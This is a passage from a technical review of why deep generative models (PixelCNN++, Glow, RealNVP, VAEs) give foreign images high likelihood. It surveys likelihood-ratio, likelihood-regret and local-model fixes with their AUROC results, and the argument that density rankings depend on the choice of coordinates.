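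Ren and colleagues train the background model on noisy copies of the training images, in which each pixel value has probability $\mu$ of being replaced by a random one. The right amount of noise should destroy the content but preserve the general statistics of the background, and this doesn't require identifying which pixels are background. The background model has the same architecture as the first model. Its training can include a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, known as $L_2$ regularisation, to reduce memorisation of details.

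The assumptions are rough. A referee for NeurIPS (2019), where the paper appeared, questioned in a published review whether the two parts are independent, giving the example of a background effect that darkens the whole image. The requirement that both models fit the background equally well, which Serrà and colleagues also criticise, can't hold exactly either. If $\mu$ is 0.3, a perfect model of the noisy images gives no pixel value a probability above about 0.7, so its negative log-likelihood is at least half a bit for every pixel. The main model's might be close to zero for pixels in a black background.

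### Results on images

Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for both models. When the main model was trained on FashionMNIST, its log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of black (zero-valued) pixels in an image. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals in FashionMNIST and the digit 1 in MNIST, both of which leave much of the image empty. In per-pixel maps, the background contributed most of the likelihood, while the object contributed most of the ratio.

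Across ten training runs, the average AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.089 for the likelihood to 0.994 for the ratio. Without the weight penalty, the ratio averaged 0.973. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the average rose from 0.095 to 0.931, and the penalty made no difference. An ensemble of 20 classifiers scored slightly higher on SVHN, at 0.946, but it required labels for the training images.

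A comparison in the same paper makes it less clear why the method works. A classifier can estimate a likelihood ratio without modelling either density. If it learns to separate equal numbers of inputs from two sources, the ratio of its output probabilities approximates the ratio of the densities. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this approach to find foreign objects pixel by pixel. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell their training images from noisy copies, and its AUROC was 0.455 on MNIST and 0.508 on SVHN.

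For the same amount of noise, the classifier and the pair of PixelCNN++ models should approximate the same ratio. The classifier used less noise, at most 10% of pixels, so the comparison isn't exact. But the large difference suggests that the success on MNIST and SVHN depends on how the PixelCNN++ networks behave far from both the clean and noisy training images. The Neyman-Pearson lemma doesn't guarantee that behaviour, because noisy photographs of clothes don't have the same distribution as handwritten digits.

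### Bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues began with the problem of identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. Software that does this could help diagnose infections such as sepsis, but it will also encounter bacteria that were not in its training data. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified yet.

"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" introduces a benchmark that divides bacteria by date of discovery. Ten genera known before 2011 are the in-distribution classes. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 are for tuning, and sixty discovered later are the out-of-distribution test classes. Each input is a DNA sequence of 250 bases, and an autoregressive LSTM computes its likelihood.

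The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626 on this benchmark, so it ranked familiar sequences above foreign ones only slightly more often than chance. Ren and colleagues traced part of the problem to the likelihood's heavy dependence on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. A foreign sequence could score well because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern characteristic of the ten familiar genera.

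The log-ratio was roughly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC to 0.755, while the best of the other methods tested reached 0.697. At a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate fell only from 66% to 47%, still far too high for routine diagnosis. Detection worked better for bacteria that are genetically farther from the training classes. The AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea*, for instance, but 0.591 for *Rhizobacter*, a closer relative. The gain was much larger for FashionMNIST and MNIST, perhaps because those two datasets differ much more obviously than two genera of bacteria do.

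### Tuning the noise

Ren and colleagues used foreign data to help choose the noise rate $\mu$ and the penalty $\lambda$. They used NotMNIST's letters for the FashionMNIST model, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model. None of these were the final test data. But Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, object that the method still relies on a known foreign dataset, and that the choice of noise uses knowledge of what confuses the model. A detector for unknown anomalies would have neither the dataset nor that knowledge.

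Performance depends heavily on the choice of settings. Ren and colleagues report the AUROC on NotMNIST for nine combinations of $\mu$ and $\lambda$. It ranges from 0.358 to 0.798, and six of the nine combinations do worse than guessing.

Ren and colleagues address this by tuning on simulated foreign data, made by randomly changing 2% of the pixels in familiar images. They chose $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$ this way and got an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST, not much below the 0.994 they got by tuning on NotMNIST. However, they report an AUROC of only 0.414 on NotMNIST with the same setting. A user who had only the simulated data couldn't have known that this setting works for digits but fails for letters.

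The answer is more convincing for DNA, where simulated and real foreign sequences led to the same setting. But Ren and colleagues based the simulated mutation rate of 10% on the known similarity of about 90% between bacteria of the same family. Few applications have such a good estimate of how much an anomaly will differ from the training data.

### Tests by other groups

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) and *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) later tested the method on VAEs, and one of them also tested it on Glow. The table gives AUROCs for the ratio. A dash marks a pair for which Ren and colleagues reported no result.

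| Training data, foreign data | PixelCNN++ (Ren and colleagues) | VAE (Xiao and colleagues) | VAE (Choi, Yoon and colleagues) | Glow (Choi, Yoon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.994 | 0.924 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.931 | 0.265 | 0.050 | 0.479 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | – | 0.447 | 0.333 | 0.732 |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | – | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, images of one colour | – | 0.470 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

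The improvement on MNIST carried over to other models reasonably well, but the improvement on SVHN did not. With Glow, the reversal on the simplest images also remained almost complete after taking the ratio. Both groups were proposing rival scores, so they had less reason to tune this one carefully, although Xiao and colleagues tried three noise rates and kept the best. Neither group repeated the original experiments with PixelCNN++. The results therefore don't refute those of Ren and colleagues, but they show that the ratio doesn't fix the error for generative models in general.

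Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason the ratio works less well for VAEs. The ratio depends on how much better the main model predicts individual pixels than the background model does. A VAE compresses the whole image into a small set of hidden variables, which smooths out the background and reduces this difference.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues also changed the brightness of CelebA faces and scored them with ratios from VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise to the background model's training images, the AUROC was 0.010 for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness, 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 at 1.8 times normal. When they blurred the training images instead, the AUROC fell with brightness, from 0.941 for the darkest faces to 0.004 for the brightest. The faces show the same people throughout, so the ratio seems to respond strongly to brightness, which has nothing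 to do with content. The NeurIPS referee had worried about this kind of background effect.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues' own score, likelihood regret, does not use a background model. It compares the likelihood a VAE assigns to an image before and after a small adjustment to the VAE for that image alone.

During training, a VAE's encoder learns to propose hidden variables for the whole training set. For a familiar image, its proposal should already be close to the best one. For a foreign image, there may be much more room for improvement. The calculation goes as follows:

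1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder for 100 steps to raise the lower bound for this one image.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and flag the image if the difference is large.

If $\mathcal{L}(x; q)$ is the lower bound when the encoder proposes the distribution $q$, and $\hat{q}$ is the proposal after the adjustment, the regret is

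$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \hat{q}) - \mathcal{L}(x; q)$$

Xiao and colleagues describe this as a log-ratio of two likelihoods, but both terms are bounds on the same likelihood, because the decoder and the prior alone determine $p(x)$. The bound falls short of $\log p(x)$ by the KL divergence from the encoder's proposal to the true distribution of the hidden variables given the image, $p(z \mid x)$. Subtracting therefore cancels $\log p(x)$ exactly:

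$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x)) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat{q} \,\|\, p(z \mid x))$$

The regret measures how poor the encoder's first proposal was, not how probable the image is. With an exact likelihood, the regret would be zero for every image.

The table gives AUROCs from Xiao and colleagues and from a rerun by Choi, Yoon and colleagues, who used their own VAEs. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

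| Training data, foreign data | Likelihood | Regret | Regret, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.682 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10, images of one colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, random pixels | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Regret removes the reversal on MNIST and SVHN without failing on noise, and the rerun confirms this. It is much weaker on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble CIFAR-10's, and in the rerun it was close to chance on LSUN. It can also be somewhat less accurate where the likelihood already works. For a VAE trained on SVHN, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.982 for the likelihood and 0.924 for regret.

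The method works only if the adjustment is limited. When Xiao and colleagues let the decoder change too, the VAE could fit any image, whether or not it resembled the training data, and the AUROC on MNIST fell to 0.124. Regret therefore suits VAEs but doesn't transfer easily to Glow or PixelCNN++, which have no small set of hidden variables to restrict the adjustment. Regret is also slow, because every image needs its own optimisation. Choi, Yoon and colleagues measured about 2.5 images per second on a graphics processor, and Havtorn and colleagues warn that the computation grows with the large VAEs needed for complex data.

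Both groups propose methods similar to regret that need less computation. Choi, Yoon and colleagues use a single gradient computation to estimate how much the model would improve if the image joined its training data. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, their method processed about 110 images per second, and its AUROC on a mixture of foreign datasets was 0.918, against 0.913 for regret. It also works with Glow, reaching 0.940 on SVHN, but with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST it reached only 0.562 on MNIST. Havtorn and colleagues use a VAE with several layers of hidden variables. They compare its usual bound on $\log p(x)$ with one that ignores what the encoder infers about the lowest layers, which hold fine detail. The $\log p(x)$ term cancels in this comparison too.

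### Choosing a reference before the anomalies arrive

Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not a patch for a broken one. The lemma does support this for two known distributions. But almost any score can be written as a ratio. They show, for example, that using the entropy $H$ of a classifier's predictions as the anomaly score is equivalent to a ratio test with

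$$p_{\text{out}}(x) \propto e^{H(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

Replacing $H$ with another score gives another reference distribution, as long as the result can be normalised. So whether to trust a detector depends on whether its reference distribution resembles the anomalies it will encounter, not just on whether it is a ratio test.

No single reference model suits every kind of foreign data. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) notes that the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies only when both hypotheses are fully specified, and that no single test is the most powerful against every anomaly if the alternative is left open. In the Gaussian example, the ratio test designed for foreign data with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.937 on such data. If the foreign data have a standard deviation of 3 instead, the same test has an AUROC of 0.205, while the plain likelihood threshold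 it replaced has an AUROC of 0.795.

For images, the reference also determines what counts as content. Zhang and Wischik propose defining the content, or semantics, of the familiar data as the features that the reference lacks. If the reference is a background model trained on noisy images, content then includes everything the noise destroys, even fine texture that a person might consider irrelevant. Zhang and Wischik don't settle which references work across many kinds of foreign data. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, real images from other sources worked better as a reference than altered training images. Zhang and Wischik suspect this is because the real images were more like the foreign images in the tests, or partly came from the same domains.

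## What do these networks learn about images?

A likelihood ratio cancels whatever its two models have in common, which is a great deal even when they were trained on quite different photographs. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained a Glow on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small photographs, and compared it with Glows trained on single datasets. On CIFAR-10, the general model scored 3.41 bits per dimension and the model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.40, a difference of about 31 bits per image out of more than 10,000. The collection includes the CIFAR-10 pictures, but leaving them out hardly changed the result. The gap was larger on SVHN, where the general model scored 2.34 and the specialised one 2.07.

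The models also rank individual images similarly. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the general collection, the Spearman correlation between the likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair. A model trained only on house numbers therefore ranks images in almost the same order as one trained on animals and vehicles.

The entropy identity does not explain why the KL divergence from house numbers to a CIFAR-10 model is so small. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, mostly learn low-level regularities such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. These regularities hold in nearly all photographs, so what a network learns from one dataset also lets it encode another in few bits.

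### Predicting a pixel from 24 neighbours

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this idea by building a PixelCNN that can't use anything except neighbouring pixels. Instead of all the earlier pixels, this local model uses only those within a distance $h$, the horizon:

$$p_l(x) = \prod_{i,j} p\left(x_{ij} \mid x_{[i-h:i-1,\; j-h:j+h]},\; x_{[i,\; j-h:j-1]}\right)$$

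With $h = 3$, the model uses 24 pixels: three rows of seven above the current pixel and three pixels to its left. Images it generates have consistent texture but no recognisable objects. The table compares the model with a full PixelCNN, in bits per dimension. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training data | Images scored | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
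| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Uniform guessing takes 8 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the full model saves 4.88 of these bits. The local model, which uses only 24 neighbours, saves 4.75, or about 97% as much. Using the rest of the image saves the other 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per photograph, but saves nothing on house numbers. This narrows the gap between the two datasets from 1.12 bits per dimension to 0.99, far too small a change to reverse the ranking.

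Zhang and colleagues also varied the horizon. Widening it from two pixels to five improved the FashionMNIST model's score on its own data from 2.93 to 2.88 and worsened its score on MNIST from 1.48 to 1.51. They conclude that non-local features are specific to a dataset and that learning them hurts performance on other data. The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit, because the change on MNIST is tiny and a wider horizon slightly improved the CIFAR-10 model's score on SVHN.

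Schirrmeister and colleagues found that local structure also dominates in Glow. They cut images into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, trained a small Glow on the patches alone, and added up its log-likelihoods over each image. The totals had a correlation above 0.95 with the likelihoods from full Glows. Even a score based on a histogram of how much each pixel differs from the average of its immediate neighbours had a correlation above 0.83.

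Their most telling test separates an image's content from its low-level statistics. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a person, the result looks much more like the image that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the phases.

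### Inside a coupling layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined how a flow trained on clothes can predict the pixels of a digit. In each coupling layer, a mask hides the part of the input that the layer will shift and scale, $x_{\text{change}}$, and leaves the rest, $x_{\text{id}}$, visible:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \odot \exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right)$$

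The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. A small network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ from the visible part. Training favours large scales because each log-scale adds to the volume term, but a large scale also magnifies what remains after the shift and so pushes the output away from the dense centre of the Gaussian. The scale can therefore be large only where $-t$ predicts the hidden value well.

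A single layer whose output goes straight to the Gaussian shows how much accuracy is worth. If the prediction is off by $\epsilon$, the hidden value contributes

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 e^{2s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

to the log-likelihood. This is largest when $e^s = 1/\epsilon$, where it equals $-\log\epsilon$ plus a constant. Halving the error thus adds $\log 2$, exactly one bit, for every predicted value. Real flows stack many layers, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a flow could favour SVHN by about one bit per dimension if it predicted house numbers with half the error it makes on photographs.

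RealNVP usually uses a checkerboard mask, which hides every second pixel and leaves its neighbours visible. RealNVP and Glow also mask whole channels, but they first rearrange the image so that neighbouring pixels are in different channels, which has a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the layers of a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST easily predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits. The scales were largest in backgrounds and in large patches of one colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. This gives a mechanism for the earlier findings about simple images and empty backgrounds.

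Removing neighbouring pixels with a horizontal mask exposed a second mechanism. Each layer then had to predict one half of the image from the other, and the top of an unfamiliar digit can't be inferred from its bottom. The first layer predicted poorly, but the second and third reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, for digits as well as clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decodes it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation. It works for any image with enough regularity because the layers pass on information about the actual image.

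They also looked at the noise that flows output when given an image. Ideally it would look random, but the outline of an MNIST digit was visible in the output of a flow trained on FashionMNIST, especially after they averaged the outputs for 40 copies of the image, each with different dequantisation noise. Each position in the output still corresponds to a position in the image, so the output mainly records how the image looks.

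However, these flows learn something about content. In a RealNVP trained on CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the noise for a central 10-by-10-pixel square with new random values and ran the network backwards. The surroundings stayed almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the square, even when the original picture came from SVHN or CIFAR-10. The network can generate faces, but this ability has little effect on the likelihoods it assigns.

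### Changing the network

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that maximum-likelihood training alone doesn't determine which out-of-distribution images get high densities. They prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of out-of-distribution images. The construction keeps the original density inside tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the out-of-distribution ones. Which of these densities a network learns must then depend on its design and training procedure.

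The proof is weaker than it sounds because the density it constructs is zero on almost any new photograph, so a test set would reveal the flaw. The mixture argument of Theis and colleagues is more convincing. An equal mixture of a good model of photographs and a model of house numbers loses at most one bit per photograph compared with the good model alone, or about 0.0003 bits per dimension, so training would hardly penalise it.

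Flows can be trained to separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and it cleanly separated every pair they tried. But the separation didn't generalise to other data. After training to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA's faces, the flow still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

They then kept ordinary training but made the two shortcuts harder to use. One experiment compared three masks in RealNVPs of the same size. With the checkerboard mask, the flows assigned higher likelihood to MNIST than to FashionMNIST and to SVHN than to CelebA, as usual. The horizontal mask improved both rankings but corrected neither. The third, a "cycle-mask", divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so information has to pass through several layers before it returns to the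 quadrant where it started. This flow gave FashionMNIST a higher average likelihood than MNIST, but CelebA still scored slightly below SVHN.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues forced the computation of $s$ and $t$ through a bottleneck, a layer with few values. With 100 values, the flow assigned higher likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST, and with 50 or 10 the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped less. Given an MNIST digit, some middle layers of the narrowest network produced predictions that resembled clothes. On CelebA, a bottleneck also helped, but SVHN still received slightly higher likelihoods. They published histograms for the masks and bottlenecks, not AUROCs, and say that the changes don't completely solve the problem.

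Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, so that each value can depend on any other, with no preference for nearby ones. The AUROC for a FashionMNIST model on MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. But the model fit FashionMNIST itself much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, an increase of almost 1,500 bits per image. It also had fewer layers and used fixed random matrices where Glow learns them, so the convolutions weren't the only difference. In the bottleneck experiment, by contrast, narrowing the bottleneck lowered MNIST's likelihood and left FashionMNIST's about the same.

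Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, instead changed the noise distribution. A standard Gaussian forms one cluster, while a dataset of shoes, bags and trousers forms several. A continuous, invertible network can't split one cluster into several, so it maps some of the Gaussian's dense region to the space between the data clusters. They illustrated this with a flow trained on two clusters in two dimensions. Points between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of in-distribution data. Replacing the Gaussian with a mixture of two Gaussians lowered the average for those points to −40.11.

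For images, the models were trained on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers, with the labels used to assign each class to its own component of the mixture. This raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST from 1,372 to 2,680 with Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 with a VAE, enough for both models to correctly rank MNIST as less likely than the training classes. Training Glow on just one class with an ordinary Gaussian didn't have this effect. MNIST then averaged 1,792 or 1,595, depending on the class, so the benefit doesn't come simply from giving each component more uniform data.

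A likelier reason is that the labels turn one coordinate of the noise into something like a classifier. Glow's components were centred at −50 and +50 on that coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. A digit midway between them loses $50^2/2 = 1{,}250$ nats from that coordinate alone, of the same order as the rise in the measured values. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the distance between components strongly affects the result.

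The method worked less well on varied data. With four classes of clothing, it reduced the problem but did not remove it. For CIFAR-10, even a single class was too diverse, so they used one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered SVHN's likelihood but had only a limited effect with Glow. They conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex datasets, even with prior knowledge of the classes.

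### Scoring the higher levels

Researchers can also keep the network and remove the local part of its score. The table gives AUROCs for five such attempts, with the plain likelihood for comparison where the papers report it. Schirrmeister and colleagues used Glow, Zhang and colleagues used PixelCNN, Havtorn and colleagues used VAEs with several layers of hidden variables, and Kirichenko and colleagues used RealNVP. The models in the first three columns were trained on CIFAR-10, and those in the last column on FashionMNIST.

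| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.088 | – | 0.517 | 0.15 |
| Glow, ratio to a general Glow | 0.939 | – | 0.668 | – |
| Glow, last scale only | 0.929 | – | 0.600 | – |
| PixelCNN, likelihood | 0.113 | 0.602 | – | 0.074 |
| PixelCNN, ratio of full to local model | 0.969 | 0.949 | – | 1.000 |
| Hierarchical VAE, likelihood bound | – | – | – | 0.268 |
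| Hierarchical VAE, ratio of two bounds | 0.891 | – | – | 0.984 |
| RealNVP, likelihood of pixels | 0.060 | 0.560 | – | 0.108 |
| RealNVP, likelihood of pretrained features | 0.733 | 1.000 | – | – |

**A model of general images.** Schirrmeister and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 as a small part of the distribution of all natural images. They take an image's log-likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and subtract its log-likelihood under a general Glow, trained on Tiny Images. This leaves what is particular to CIFAR-10. With SVHN as the training data, likelihood alone already detected CIFAR-10 well, with an AUROC of 0.983. Subtracting the general Glow's log-likelihood raised the AUROC to 1.000, whereas subtracting the PNG file size lowered it to 0.744.

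The two networks need the same design. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired the CIFAR-10 Glow with a general PixelCNN++, the AUROC on SVHN was only 0.166. PixelCNN++ codes CIFAR-10 much more efficiently than Glow but has a smaller advantage on SVHN, so the ratio mostly measured the difference between the designs. Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested magnetic resonance images, with one type of scan as familiar data and three other types as foreign. The AUROC was 0.533 for the likelihood alone, 0.683 for the ratio with the Tiny Images model as reference, and 0.783 for the ratio with a model trained on all four types of scan as reference.

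**The last scale of Glow.** Glow works at three scales. After each of the first two, half of the remaining values go directly to the noise and the rest continue, so the last scale handles only 768 of the 3,072 values, on a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the last-scale values of a photograph and a house number and inverted the network, the object in the picture changed with them. The last scale's contributions to the log-likelihood had an average correlation of 0.26 between Glows trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. The first, second and third scales, each used alone as a score on SVHN, had AUROCs of 0.070, 0.135 and 0.929.

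Zhang and colleagues divide the full PixelCNN's likelihood by that of the local one. The log of this ratio averages about 400 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph, 60 for a face and zero for a house number, which explains why the ratio separates them. The method needs no extra data. They didn't test it on CIFAR-100, arguing that datasets with overlapping classes aren't truly out-of-distribution for each other. Its performance on the hardest pair in the table is therefore unknown.

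**Hierarchical VAEs.** The hidden variables of a hierarchical VAE form a chain from $z_L$ down to $z_1$. Each variable helps to predict the one below it, and the decoder produces the image from $z_1$. Havtorn and colleagues trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, and found that features were strongly correlated between the two encoders in early layers, but less so in later ones. The FashionMNIST model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well.

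They then sampled the $k$ lowest layers from the model's predictions, given the layers above, instead of using what the encoder inferred about them. As $k$ increased, the reconstructed digits looked more and more like clothes. In a model of faces, unusual sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. Sampling the lowest layers this way also reversed the ranking of the datasets. For a ten-layer VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary bound gave 3.46 bits per dimension for photographs and 2.35 for house numbers. With $k = 2$, the values were 19.7 and 25.1.

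The new bound was still a poor detector, because the scores of individual images overlapped heavily. With the FashionMNIST model, its AUROC on MNIST was at most about 0.6. Subtracting the new bound from the ordinary one gave the much better results in the table. But Havtorn and colleagues chose $k$ separately for each foreign dataset to get the highest AUROC, so these results are probably optimistic.

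It's also uncertain whether higher layers generally represent content. *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* (2017) argues that typical hierarchical VAEs don't learn a hierarchy of features. *Missing Data Imputation and Acquisition with Deep Hierarchical Models* (2022) describes a related problem in which a network with a powerful decoder tends to use only its shallowest layers. Havtorn and colleagues took measures against this, including connections that skip layers, so their method may not work with every hierarchical VAE.

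**Features from a classifier.** Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features. They tested all six pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. In-distribution images received higher likelihood on average in every pairing, and the AUROC was above 0.999 in all but CIFAR-10 with SVHN. Because the features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels. Maximum-likelihood training worked here, but EfficientNet had already extracted the images' content.

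### Cause or contributor

In the experiments on FashionMNIST and MNIST, changing the architecture was enough to change which dataset received the higher likelihood. A cycle-mask, a narrow bottleneck and a fully connected network each did this with the same images and ordinary likelihood training. The evidence is weaker for colour images. Neither the cycle-mask nor the bottleneck gave CelebA a higher likelihood than SVHN, and Schirrmeister and colleagues report the fully connected network's detection results only for the greyscale pair. The clear corrections on SVHN came from changing the score or the input.

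The details of coupling layers can't be the general cause, because PixelCNNs and VAEs fail in the same way. A PixelCNN has no coupling layers and no invertible map to noise, and a VAE compresses the whole image into hidden variables. The reversal doesn't require convolutions either, though these networks normally share them and they might bias all of them toward local patterns. Wang and colleagues got the same reversal from a single Gaussian fitted to pixel values. Ordinary file formats, which nobody trained on either dataset, also store the house numbers in SVHN in fewer bits than the images in CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, FLIF needed 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN, and WebP needed 4.61 and 3.04.

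Architecture is therefore better described as a contributor than as the main cause. It determines how easily a network can exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but that similarity is a property of the images, and house numbers have more of it than photographs do. A model that ignored it would compress photographs very poorly. It would be strong evidence that architecture is the main cause if a network fit CIFAR-10 as well as Glow does and, after ordinary training, gave house numbers the lower likelihood, but none of these papers reports such a network.

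## Would a perfect density model identify anomalies?

Nobody has a perfect density model of photographs to test, so researchers can only reason about one mathematically. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue that such a model might not identify anomalies, even in one dimension, because density depends on how the inputs are represented. Shafaei and colleagues had assumed that a perfect model would solve outlier detection.

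### The same data in other coordinates

Suppose a waiting time of $x$ minutes has density $e^{-x}$, so short waits are common and long ones rare. Recording the wait as $v = \sqrt{1 - e^{-x}}$, a number between 0 and 1, preserves all the information because the transformation is invertible. The probability that $v$ is below a given value in this range is the square of that value, so $v$ has density $2v$. The table also includes $u = 1 - e^{-x}$, another invertible transformation of $x$.

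| Wait | Density in $x$ | Density in $u$ | Density in $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 minutes | 0.905 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 minutes | 0.050 | 1 | 1.95 |

About 1% of waits last between 2.9 and 3.1 minutes, whether we record them as $x$ or $v$. These waits span an interval of length 0.2 in $x$ but only 0.0051 in $v$, so their density is about 39 times higher in $v$.

Suppose the model is perfect for each of the three variables, and Bishop's rule rejects the 5% of waits with the lowest density. With $x$, the rule rejects waits of more than 3 minutes. With $v$, it rejects waits of less than about 3 seconds, and with $u$ it can't rank the waits.

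In the general case, an invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there. Flows use this change-of-variables formula to compute likelihoods.

### How far the ranking can change

Le Lan and Dinh treat an anomaly as a property of the thing observed, regardless of how it is represented. They propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's decisions should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of representation. Classification meets this standard, because if $c(x)$ is a perfect classifier for $x$ and $z = f(x)$, then $c(f^{-1}(z))$ is a perfect classifier for $z$.

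Le Lan and Dinh use several constructions to show how badly density thresholds violate the principle. One replaces each coordinate in turn with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it, as $u$ does for the waiting time. Under weak conditions, this turns any distribution into a uniform one on the unit cube, where every point has density 1. The typicality test fails there too, because the entropy and every log-density are zero, which makes every point perfectly typical.

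Another construction produces almost any ranking one likes. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, leave all coordinates but the last unchanged, and replace the last with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_{<D}, t)}{s(x_{<D}, t)}\,dt$$

This map stretches space by the factor $p/s$, so the new density is $p/(p/s) = s$. For example, suppose a region of normal inputs holds 5% of the probability, and $s$ is 0.1 inside it and 1 outside, apart from some smoothing at the edge. The entropy is then about 0.115 nats. Points outside the region have a negative log-density of 0, which is close to the entropy, while points inside have 2.30. Both the density threshold and the typicality test therefore flag the normal inputs inside the region as anomalies.

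Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh show how to swap any two interior points in two or more dimensions without changing the distribution. They make the distribution uniform, rotate a small area around the points' midpoint by an angle that fades to zero at the edge, and then reverse the step that made it uniform. Two flows could therefore both turn photographs into perfect Gaussian noise, even if one maps a given photograph to the centre and the other maps it to the shell where most of the noise lies.

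The swap argument also applies to detectors that don't rely on density. A detector that used only the distribution and satisfied the principle would have to treat the two swapped points alike, because the swap leaves the distribution unchanged. The same holds for every other pair of points, so the detector would have to flag everything or nothing. Any useful detector must therefore either violate the principle or use some knowledge besides the distribution.

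### Do pixels have a special status?

Some coordinate changes don't affect how images rank by density. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear change multiplies every density by the same constant, which preserves the ranking. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 is therefore harmless.

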